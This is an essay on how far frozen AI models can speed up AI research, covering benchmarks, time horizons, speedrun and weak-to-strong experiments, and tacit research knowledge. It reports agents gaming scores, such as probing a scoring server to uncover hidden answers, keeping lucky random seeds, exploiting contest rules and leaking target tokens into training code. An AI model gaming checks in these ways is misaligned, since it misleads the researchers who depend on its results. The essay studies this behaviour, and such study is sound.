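In its June 2026 essay, the Anthropic Institute argues that AI research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good research taste. Its argument has four steps:

1. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer, arrive years apart.
2. Most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
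3. Claude is already very good at that kind of work.
4. Setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people spend most of their time on this part and Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more research than before.

The institute concludes that even a conservative reading of its evidence implies "compounding acceleration". METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, had already made part of this point in its May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's own risk reports. It criticised the report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before full automation.

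The conclusion holds, up to a limit, for research that people direct. If direction is between 1% and 9% of the work, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at between 11 and 100 times. Each model generation brings the lab closer to that cap, where the gains stop compounding. The same essay describes hypothetical companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000, while people still set the directions. A gain of 100 to 1,000 times would require the human share of the work to fall to between 1% and 0.1%. Either models would have to choose some of the directions, or each human decision would have to cover far more work than it does now.

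The single-digit percentage is uncertain. It fits how the 2024 interviewees said they spent their time, but there were only eight of them, and Owen found it hard to separate planning from the tasks around it. The essay does not explain how the institute arrived at the figure.

Most days and most papers may bring only incremental progress, but a rare idea can contribute as much as a great many small improvements. In a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, for example, the transformer was many times as efficient as the older design. If frozen models speed up everything except the search for such ideas, progress between them will be fast at first and then slow down as researchers run out of ways to improve the current design. But people who can test their ideas in a day may find the next major advance sooner.

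### Too much to review and too many ideas

Anthropic's experience since then suggests that one limit is code review, where a backlog has built up. Some of the researchers Owen interviewed had expected this. They pointed out that someone has to check an unreliable system's work, and that checking it might use up the time saved.

Anthropic responded by having an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That is impressive, because very good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds. Looking for bugs is close to a bounded task, and models will probably get better at it, but deciding whether a change is worth making is harder to delegate to a model.

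Research results also need checking. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematics in October 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematics has unusually clear standards of correctness, whereas refuting a claim that a new training method works may take an expensive experiment.

The other bottleneck at Anthropic is that staff who work with Claude come up with ideas for far more projects and tools than the company can pursue. This counts against the view that research will stall for lack of ideas, but it makes choosing among them more important. The institute acknowledges the objection that choosing the problems matters most, and that a model that can't choose them well is only a capable assistant.

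The speed-up from frozen models could depend heavily on how well researchers choose projects. Suppose a researcher used to finish one project every ten weeks, and half of her projects produced something useful. With frozen models she finishes five in the same time. If she chooses as well as before, she gets five times as many useful results. If she now has to choose in a hurry and only one project in five succeeds, she gets twice as many. Her success rate would have to fall to one in ten before poor choices cancelled the gain from faster work.

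Recent evidence suggests that choosing and judging have not yet stopped AI research from accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where a shortage of judgement would be least visible.

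OpenAI's staff still complain about their agents' research judgement. According to The Rundown AI, those interviewed said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

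## How well do frozen models carry out bounded research tasks?

Frozen models now do some bounded research tasks better than skilled people given a few hours or days. They make much smaller gains on problems that experts have already worked on for years, and they still fail at many of the ordinary tasks researchers give them.

### A 52-fold speed-up

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

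The score depends on how much waste the starting code contained, so it does not mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times as fast. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, but the hardware needs only 2 seconds for the necessary arithmetic. A perfect rewrite makes it 50 times as fast. If engineers had already cut the time to 2.5 seconds, the same rewrite would make it only 1.25 times as fast. AI companies have strong reasons to remove waste from the code for their largest training runs, so that code probably contains much less of it. Algorithmic progress also comes from getting models to learn more from each example, which faster code doesn't do.

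The human comparison covers less than a day of work, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a week. But the test was the same for every model, and the rise from 3 to 52 is a large improvement at this kind of work.

### A problem with less waste left

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants may change the training method as well as the code. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to a note by METR (2026). An early record introduced Muon, a method for adjusting weights during training that developers have since used in large models such as Kimi K2.

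Four of the 77 records credit both an AI agent and a human partner. METR rated every record by how hard the idea was to think of, and none of these four reached the top two levels. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and many recent human records were no deeper. The list also leaves out failed attempts.

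In July, METR (2026) tested six models on the contest. Each agent started from a March record of about 86 seconds and could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 produced a real speed-up of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

METR compares agents with people using an expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents usually find their gains early and then slow down, so they are better value than people only below the horizon. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, had a language model estimate the work behind other records, and concluded that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That puts the expenditure horizon at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.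 At the same rate, $10,000 of human work would buy an improvement of about 4%, more than twice what the best agent found.

These dollar figures are very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if the improvement costs $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The human estimate also excludes the cost of chips, which made up 70–90% of what most agents spent. METR thinks its agents wasted many experiments, but doubts cheaper experiments would have led them to a much larger speed-up.

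The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best agents. The favourite came from GPT-5.5, which measured where each training step lost time and then rewrote the code that feeds data to the chips. Other ideas exploited the contest's rules. One agent, for example, stopped training at the first check that met the target, which would be of little use in a real training run. Most of the changes were "fiddling with knobs", in the maintainer's words, and would not help much with other models. GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants of its solution, mostly different combinations of the same few settings.

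METR explains this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches will quickly pick what is there, so spending twice as much on it will not double the harvest. One human contributor also said that a lack of ideas had limited progress more than a lack of computing power.

Agents have set records when they could run enough experiments. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and mainly allows changes to the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the weights. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 got training down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

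In a later experiment, Prime Intellect cut off internet access so that agents could not copy other people's entries. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, so METR's dollar figures are probably out of date. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. But none produced a fundamentally new method, so newer models still have the same shortage of new ideas as the ones METR tested.

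### Nine agents and an open problem

The weak-to-strong experiment mentioned earlier gave agents more freedom. The problem was how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label the examples, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak model with 0.5 billion weights and a strong one with 4 billion. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people prefer.

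The score is the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy of the trained strong model − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels − accuracy of the weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time with correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% recovers 23% of the gap, and one that brings it to 79.4% recovers 97%. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour for each agent.

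The agents had two advantages in this comparison. They were free to invent new methods, whereas the two people were adjusting existing ones. If the people worked eight-hour days, the agents also had about seven times as many working hours. Even so, the gap between 23% and 97% is large, and the agents reached 97% in less calendar time than the people took to reach 23%.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the problem but posted its findings to a shared forum and uploaded its code for the others to use. People gave each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. More detailed instructions did not help. In early trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents with no set procedure, because the sequence made them run full experiments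 before they had tested an idea on a small scale.

The agents also gamed the score. They could not see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some agents took the five examples they were least sure of, changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the answers. Another agent trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it. In a separate task about judging computer programs, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak model's labels. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they blocked the old ones.

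The team used chat preferences for the main experiment because that task was the hardest to game, then tried two of the resulting methods on mathematics and programming. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. Cheating alone therefore does not explain the 97%, although unlimited access to the score probably raised it somewhat.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods in Anthropic's production training system, using Claude Sonnet 4. This method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. It finds cases where the strong model's predictions suggest that the weak model has made a mistake, corrects those labels and trains on the result. In production it improved accuracy by half a point, which could have been chance. Sonnet's preferences between the replies were too slight to correct many labels.

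Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for these preferences in the wrong way, because they had the model choose A or B without reasoning first. One trial of one method can't show whether they are right. Finding out would take more experiments on a larger model, which were not part of the task the agents had solved.

### The jobs that researchers actually delegate

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete tasks from its own staff without human help. In October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

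These are estimates. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each session had succeeded, and it left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. These probably include many tasks without a clear test of success. The mix of tasks also changes as researchers get used to the agents. They may hand over harder work, which would hide some of the progress, or learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at, which would exaggerate it.

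Human help played a part in more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours. If the help was necessary each time, agents completed more than twice as many of these tasks with a person watching over them as they would have alone. The higher rate is the relevant one for research that people direct, though the person's time should also be counted. A measure of full automation should include only the unaided successes.

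The type of task matters as well as its length. Models have 79% success at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code that serves models to users, a larger gap than the one between the two time bands. Serving code can be tested for speed and correctness, as can the code in Anthropic's test, which models are very good at making faster. But Anthropic's test gives the model everything it needs in a small package. Serving code has to work with the company's hardware, its other software and the demands of real users, all of which a newcomer would need time to learn. Missing context of this kind would explain the low success rate, but OpenAI's figures don't show whether it is the cause.

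Anthropic has published a more favorable figure for its own staff's sessions with Claude. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended problems staff gave it, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. But Claude judged the sessions itself, and Anthropic sorted them by type of problem instead of by human working time, so the figure can't show that Anthropic's models are better than OpenAI's at the same work.

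### How METR measures time horizons

Time horizons are meant to put such results on a common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had models attempt the same ones. METR then fits a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t is

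1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 80%. If b is 1, it is a quarter of h.

On this measure, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months more recently. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Estimates for such long tasks are uncertain. As of its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the times for the rest. The trend also depended somewhat on which tasks METR included.

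In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

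### Naam's objection

Shortly after that update, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compares forecasts of the 80% time horizon with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the benchmark-based estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the latter works out to about 12 minutes.

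Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He says this is largely because benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark as right or wrong over the messier work of a real job. If he is right, forecasts that extend the benchmark trend will predict automated research too early.

As a rough check, the table applies METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates, placing each time band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

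| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The estimated 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes and hardly grows, while the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the benchmark trend. These estimates could easily be far off, because there are only two data points for each month and the 80% horizon is far below the range they cover. But they suggest that Naam's conclusion about slow progress depends heavily on the 80% threshold. The difference in horizon length is harder to dismiss, because even the 50% horizon is several times shorter than the 16 hours METR measured for an Anthropic model in the spring.

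One reply that Naam discusses is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. People had completed METR's original tasks, but a researcher at a company may ask for something that nobody could do, perhaps because the data doesn't exist or the idea behind the request is wrong. Suppose this is true of 15% of requests, and b is 1. The 50% horizon then falls only from h to 0.7h, but the 80% horizon falls from h/4 to h/16. If 19% are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to h/80, and above 20% even a perfect model has no 80% horizon. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80%, but not much of it at 50%. To find the actual share, OpenAI would have to ask skilled people to attempt a sample of the tasks that its agents failed.

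Another reply is that Naam's larger benchmark numbers rely on time horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured directly by METR. Errors in these estimates would change his ratios. Anthropic may also be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published anything as detailed as OpenAI has, and he criticises it for this.

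The two sides may also time people differently. Someone who knows a codebase well might need an hour for a change that takes a skilled newcomer a day. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the codebase and METR's timings come from newcomers, OpenAI would count that change as one hour and METR would count it as eight. Adjusting for this difference would narrow the gap, but the difference would also support part of Naam's argument, because a company's alternative to the agent is usually someone who already knows the codebase.

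Naam's objection is strongest against forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do unsupervised. It applies less directly to the forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027. They changed their forecast because of an estimate of Anthropic's overall pace of progress, and that pace could rise even if agents still need frequent help.

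### Which tasks suit a frozen model?

Models do best when a task has a clear score. They made training code run 52 times as fast, but could not design a test that METR's staff wanted to use. This is partly because developers can give models far more practice at tasks that a computer can check than at choosing a research direction.

Quick feedback is especially valuable to a model that cannot update its weights. Each result enters the context window and can guide the next attempt, so an agent that runs a hundred short experiments can adjust its approach after each one. A speedrun takes less than two minutes, and each training run in the weak-to-strong experiment took less than two hours. An agent working on a company's largest training runs would get far fewer results, and each would cost far more.

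The third helpful feature is that little of the context the model needs is hidden. This is the most natural explanation for the difference in results between Anthropic's speed test and OpenAI's serving code, though the evidence for it is the most indirect. The studies used different models and measures of success, and none varied one feature while holding the others fixed.

Even a task with all three features may yield little if people have already found the easy improvements. The speedrun has a clear score, fast experiments and public code, yet spending $10,000 produced a gain of only 1.5%. Companies care most about improving methods that their experts have already refined. For those methods, the 1.5% gain is probably a better guide than the 52-fold speed-up to what an agent working alone could add.

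## Can training capture the unwritten knowledge of machine-learning researchers?

Training can capture some of what machine-learning researchers know but have not written down. Models trained on the results of past experiments are much better than models without that training at predicting which of two ideas will work, and in one small test they did better than human experts. It is harder to teach a model the peculiarities of one codebase or computing cluster, and practice on real experiments doesn't always improve a model's ideas.

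### Copying a laser from a paper

The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow. If research depends on skills like these, a model that learns from text might not learn them.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how such skills spread between physics laboratories. In 1970, Canadian researchers had announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and several British laboratories were trying to build their own. Collins found that no team had succeeded from written sources alone. Every team with a working laser had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from people who understood the design but had never built one was not enough, and some teams failed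 even with an experienced builder's help.

Part of the difficulty was that the successful builders didn't know everything they were doing right. For example, one electrical lead had to be short. A team that closely copied a working laser would make it short without knowing that this mattered, while a team that followed the circuit diagram might make it too long and build a laser that didn't work. Collins concluded that scientific skill spreads more like a language, which people pick up from those who already speak it, than like a set of instructions.

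Once physicists understood the problem with the lead, though, they could explain it in a sentence, which suggests that some tacit knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has noticed it yet.

### What machine-learning researchers leave unwritten

Researchers may leave knowledge unwritten because they didn't take the trouble to record it, because their employer keeps it secret, or because they can't put it into words. Better records would solve the first problem, and secrecy isn't a problem for a company that trains a model on its own files. If people can't put a skill into words, a model has to learn it from examples, as they did.

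Whether training can capture this knowledge also depends on how widely it applies. A model can learn from public data about the field as a whole, but not about the quirks of a private computing cluster.

| | Nobody has written it down | Hard to put into words |
|---|---|---|
| **About the field** | Ideas that failed and never became papers | Which gains in small experiments will survive in a large training run |
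| **About one codebase or cluster** | Which machines tend to fail, and which setting has no effect | What a healthy training run looks like here |

Dealing with an unstable training run takes several kinds of unwritten knowledge at once. The loss, a measure of the network's prediction errors, should fall during training, but sometimes it shoots up. The cause may be bad data, a faulty chip or too high a learning rate, which makes each step change the network's weights too much. Meta published its logbook from training OPT-175B, a 2022 language model. Hardware failures forced the staff to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the loss shot up, they could often recover by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate. A model can learn that remedy from the logbook, but learning when to wait and when to step in is harder.

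Google researchers published a tuning guide in 2023, partly because people rarely documented the recipes they used to train networks. There is less material on how to spread a large training run across many chips. Owen learned in 2024 interviews that many of the details are missing from models' training data, although it was unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

Researchers also have to tell a bug from a real effect. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out ideas from language models. During its development, models several times changed the code so that it gave the network access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. Such a change improves the score even though the network has learned nothing useful. Andrej Karpathy's 2019 guide to training neural networks includes checks for silent errors, such as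 confirming that the loss before training matches that of random guessing. No list of checks covers every bug, so researchers also need a sense of which results are too good to be true.

Failed attempts are missing from the published record because researchers seldom write papers about them. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that papers also leave out the order in which ideas changed and the reasons for each change. Code versions and experiment logs can help restore the order, but only the researchers know the reasons, and people are not very good at remembering how they reasoned.

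One example is a project on turning tables of data into sentences with only a few hundred training examples. The researchers first found that copying words from the table was easy to learn from so few examples, but writing good sentences was not. Their model already switched between a part that copied and a part that wrote, so they could replace the writing part with a pretrained language model and keep the rest. A reader who saw only the finished design might learn that the combination works, but not how the researchers came to try it.

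### Papers, code and discussions

During pretraining, each piece of text changes the model's weights so that the model gets a little better at predicting the next token in that text. Papers teach the model which methods researchers reported and what results they got. Code histories add the order of changes, and online discussions add error messages and fixes. The model learns nothing from pretraining about an alternative that somebody tried and never mentioned.

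A model trained on finished texts may also learn what a convincing idea looks like instead of what works. Li and Chen ran a blind test with 26 pairs, each made up of an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge that saw only the final texts preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to a literature search did not prevent this.

Even so, current models have learned a useful amount about which ideas work. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five models 269 proposed changes to small machine-learning programs and asked them to predict the score after each change. The models saw the code but no records of earlier experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted the direction of the change in score 82% of the time, and its predictions shared about half of their variance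 with the real outcomes. Under a simple statistical model, someone who always ran the idea it ranked highest would get about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This could be a serious weakness in research, where a few large gains may matter more than many small ones. The tasks were old public competitions, which people have discussed widely online, so the models may do worse on problems that nobody has written about.

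### Training on which idea won

Developers can get more out of the same papers by training a model directly on their results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of two competing methods from conference papers, with the results removed, and asked it to predict which did better on most of the benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for searching older papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Its accuracy rose from about 51% to 77%.

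The training signal was only the name of the winner. When GPT-4.1 was also trained on its own written reasoning, its accuracy stayed at about 48%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar pattern. A model with 8 billion weights that was trained to name the winner was right 77.1% of the time, while a version that also explained its choices was right 71.4% of the time. Another version sometimes gave empty reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Like Polanyi's cyclist, the trained models can do the task better than they can explain how they do it.

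Wen and colleagues also compared their system with 25 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. They chose 45 difficult pairs, and five researchers judged each one. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the answers of the researcher who turned out to be best on each topic would have given just 27 correct answers (60%).

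The comparison is too small to show that the system is better than experts. With 45 pairs, a 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 78%. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction, and they were judging other people's ideas. They might do much better on a project they had worked on for months. Still, their vote was no better than chance on these pairs, which counts against the view that years of research give people a reliable sense of which ideas will work.

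The scoring was stricter for the models than for the people. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and an inconsistent answer counted as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score about 25%. The untrained models scored around 50%, which suggests that they did better than chance, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing.

Published papers are also a biased sample, because researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones. A model could therefore score well just by picking the newer method, but Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. In a separate test on 35 unpublished projects, accuracy was 63.6%, so the skill seems real but weaker outside published papers.

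The skill carries over only partly to other fields. In Mule and colleagues' main test, which covered NLP, the small trained model beat GPT-5 by 77.1% to 61.1%. In other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, both scored about 46%. The small model had scored less than 4% in those fields before training on NLP results, so the training helped there too. Part of that gain probably came from the model giving the same answer whichever idea came first.

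### Practice on real experiments

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise before its weights are frozen. The model proposes an idea, software carries it out and measures the result, and training makes proposals with above-average results more likely. Training uses only a single number from each experiment, which doesn't show why the idea worked or failed. It therefore can't distinguish a bad idea from one that would have succeeded on a second attempt.

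Si and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights in this way. In one task it proposed 128 ideas per round for improving the training of a small language model. The average score rose, but the best score in each round did not. After 68 rounds, 119 of the 128 ideas were one of two simple tricks, up from 51 at the start. Ideas that the model had thought about at length more often failed to run, which probably taught it to prefer simple ones.

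Cost is another obstacle. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an ordinary training run of this kind needs results for 25,600 proposals. At 45 GPU-hours per experiment, that comes to more than a million GPU-hours and over $16 million, even though the network in each experiment has only 486 million weights.

Lin and colleagues therefore replaced most experiments with predictions. A frozen model, GPT-6 Sol, read the records of real experiments and predicted how much each new proposal would help, and this prediction served as the reward. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes a similar method and its main risk, that the predictions can differ from what would really happen. To address this risk, Lin and colleagues paused training three times to run the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest, and added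 the real results to its records. The whole process used 200 real experiments.

They then tested the trained model, Qwen3.8-27B, on tasks it had not seen. The table shows the average effect of a proposal, in thousandths of a bit per byte, on how well standard language models predicted text.

| Source of the proposals | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B without training | −7.9 |
| The same model with 300 past experiments in its context window | 4.0 |
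| The same model after fine-tuning on those 300 experiments | −12.2 |
| The same model after fine-tuning on the successful ones only | −23.0 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning on predicted gains | 17.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model | 6.5 |

Fine-tuning the model on past proposals made it worse, even when all of those proposals had worked. It probably learned to write proposals that resembled the old ones, whether or not they suited the new task. In reinforcement learning, the model compared many proposals for the same task, so it could learn what made one better than another.

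What it learned also carried over to an unfamiliar family of models. When Lin and colleagues left all Qwen3 experiments out of the training, the average gain on Qwen3 was 53.7, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol given past records. This is good evidence that training can give a model knowledge of the field that nobody has written down. But the test covered only single proposals, and a research project also requires a model to decide what to do after a surprising result.

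### A laboratory's own records

A company's files contain much of what papers leave out, including failed runs, error messages and arguments between colleagues. If the company trains a model on these files, the model can learn from every line, not just a final score. It still misses what people only said aloud, or thought but never acted on.

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something like this with the records of AI agents. They trained a small model, with 4 billion weights, on about 497,000 programs that agents had run on 17 machine-learning tasks. They included failed runs because a model trained only on successful runs is worst at predicting errors. The trained model then read new programs and predicted what each would print, including any crash. It was right for 77.9% of them, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models without this training.

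The new programs came from the same 17 tasks, so this is a test of local knowledge, part of which was very simple. For programs that produced a score, the trained model predicted it to within 5% in 78% of cases, and the best larger model did so in less than 19%. Always guessing the most typical result for the task would have come that close in 55% of cases. The larger models seem to have lacked a sense of what result is normal for each task, which a newcomer to a laboratory also lacks.

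In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how helpful records from the same codebase are with how helpful records from other codebases are. They put the records in the context window of a frozen model, so their results show what the records contain, not how well a model would learn it through training. The frozen model chose which experiments to run on OLMo3-100M, a small language model. The best improvement it found was 15.8% larger with 244 records from the same codebase than with no records, and 11.6% larger with 244 records from four other codebases.

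Other people's experiments therefore provided almost three quarters of the benefit. That share may be high because all the codebases were for training similar small language models. Even so, records from elsewhere did not help the model choose experiments for one codebase, Marin.

Another example shows how records from other codebases can mislead. Changes involving Muon, the training method that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, had usually helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method predicted that a similar change would help in Nanochat. It made the results worse, because Nanochat already used Muon. Claude Opus 5, given a description of Nanochat's setup but no records, predicted almost exactly how much worse the results would be. Some mistakes that seem to come from a lack of local experience can be avoided by reading the local code.

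However, general ability did not make up for missing records. Wang and colleagues tested how well 13 models could rank experiments on OLMo3-100M by their results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The worst model with records scored 0.64, slightly higher than the best model without them, which scored 0.62. Pretraining had not given these models the information they needed about this codebase.

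### Does taste require first-hand exploration?

Some people argue that research taste is specific to a field and grows only through a researcher's own exploration. On this view, expert chemists who move into machine learning keep their general habits of inquiry but have to run many experiments before they know what is interesting there. Like Patel's saxophone students, they can't learn this from other people's notes. Taste also goes out of date as a field changes, and machine learning changes quickly.

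The prediction experiments make the strongest form of this argument hard to maintain. Wen and colleagues' system learned only from the outcomes of other people's work, yet it chose between ideas at least as well as people with years of first-hand experience. First-hand exploration also did little to improve the taste of Si and colleagues' model, which ran thousands of its own experiments and ended up repeating two tricks.

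There is better evidence for a weaker form of the argument. Lin and colleagues repeated their training without adding new results to GPT-6 Sol's records. At first, GPT-6 Sol ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 37%, below chance, as training led the other model towards new kinds of proposals and the old records became less useful for predicting results. GPT-6 Sol wrongly predicted that one kind of change to Nanochat would help, and such changes grew to 79% of the proposals for that codebase. In the version with new results, their share fell to 8% after a single update.

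The choice of experiments also mattered. Testing randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones reduced the final gain from 17.1 to 10.8, with the same number of experiments. A research system therefore seems to need results from the area it is moving into, especially about the ideas it is most confident in. But no model had to update its weights to use those results, since GPT-6 Sol read them as text. One model could also propose the ideas while another kept track of what had worked.

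*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) compared judgement and exploration more directly. At each step, an agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a frozen model chose one to run in full. Choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684 on 20 research tasks, where 1 equals the best published result. When the model chose by reading the programs and earlier results, the score was 0.711. When it could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score was 0.729. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the best, without counting the extra computing time, gave 0.748. Judgement alone therefore achieved about 40% of the possible improvement over random choice, and pilot experiments raised this to 70%.

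Pilot experiments are least reliable when the full experiment is much larger. Si and colleagues warn that the best ideas in their small tests may not work at a larger scale. The language models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had fewer than 200 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. Ko and colleagues had about 29,000 runs for each task, but a company has only a few full-size runs from which a model could learn which gains in small tests persist at full size. The company's researchers have seen no more of these runs than the model could, and they guess from a few cases, tests at intermediate sizes and theories about why a method works. None of these studies tested whether a model can learn to make such guesses from so few examples.

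## How good is the research taste of current models?

When a researcher is about to go wrong, current models can often suggest a better next step, and their first ideas for a project resemble an expert's. The models do much worse at running a whole project. In recent tests, agents dropped promising ideas after small experiments, stuck with weak ones despite bad reviews, and misinterpreted their results.

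### Why taste is hard to measure

A test of prediction can use experiments whose results are already known. Choices in ongoing research are harder to judge, because they may take months to produce results and luck affects the outcome. Even a successful project doesn't prove that the researcher chose well, because nobody tried the directions she turned down, and one of them might have worked better.

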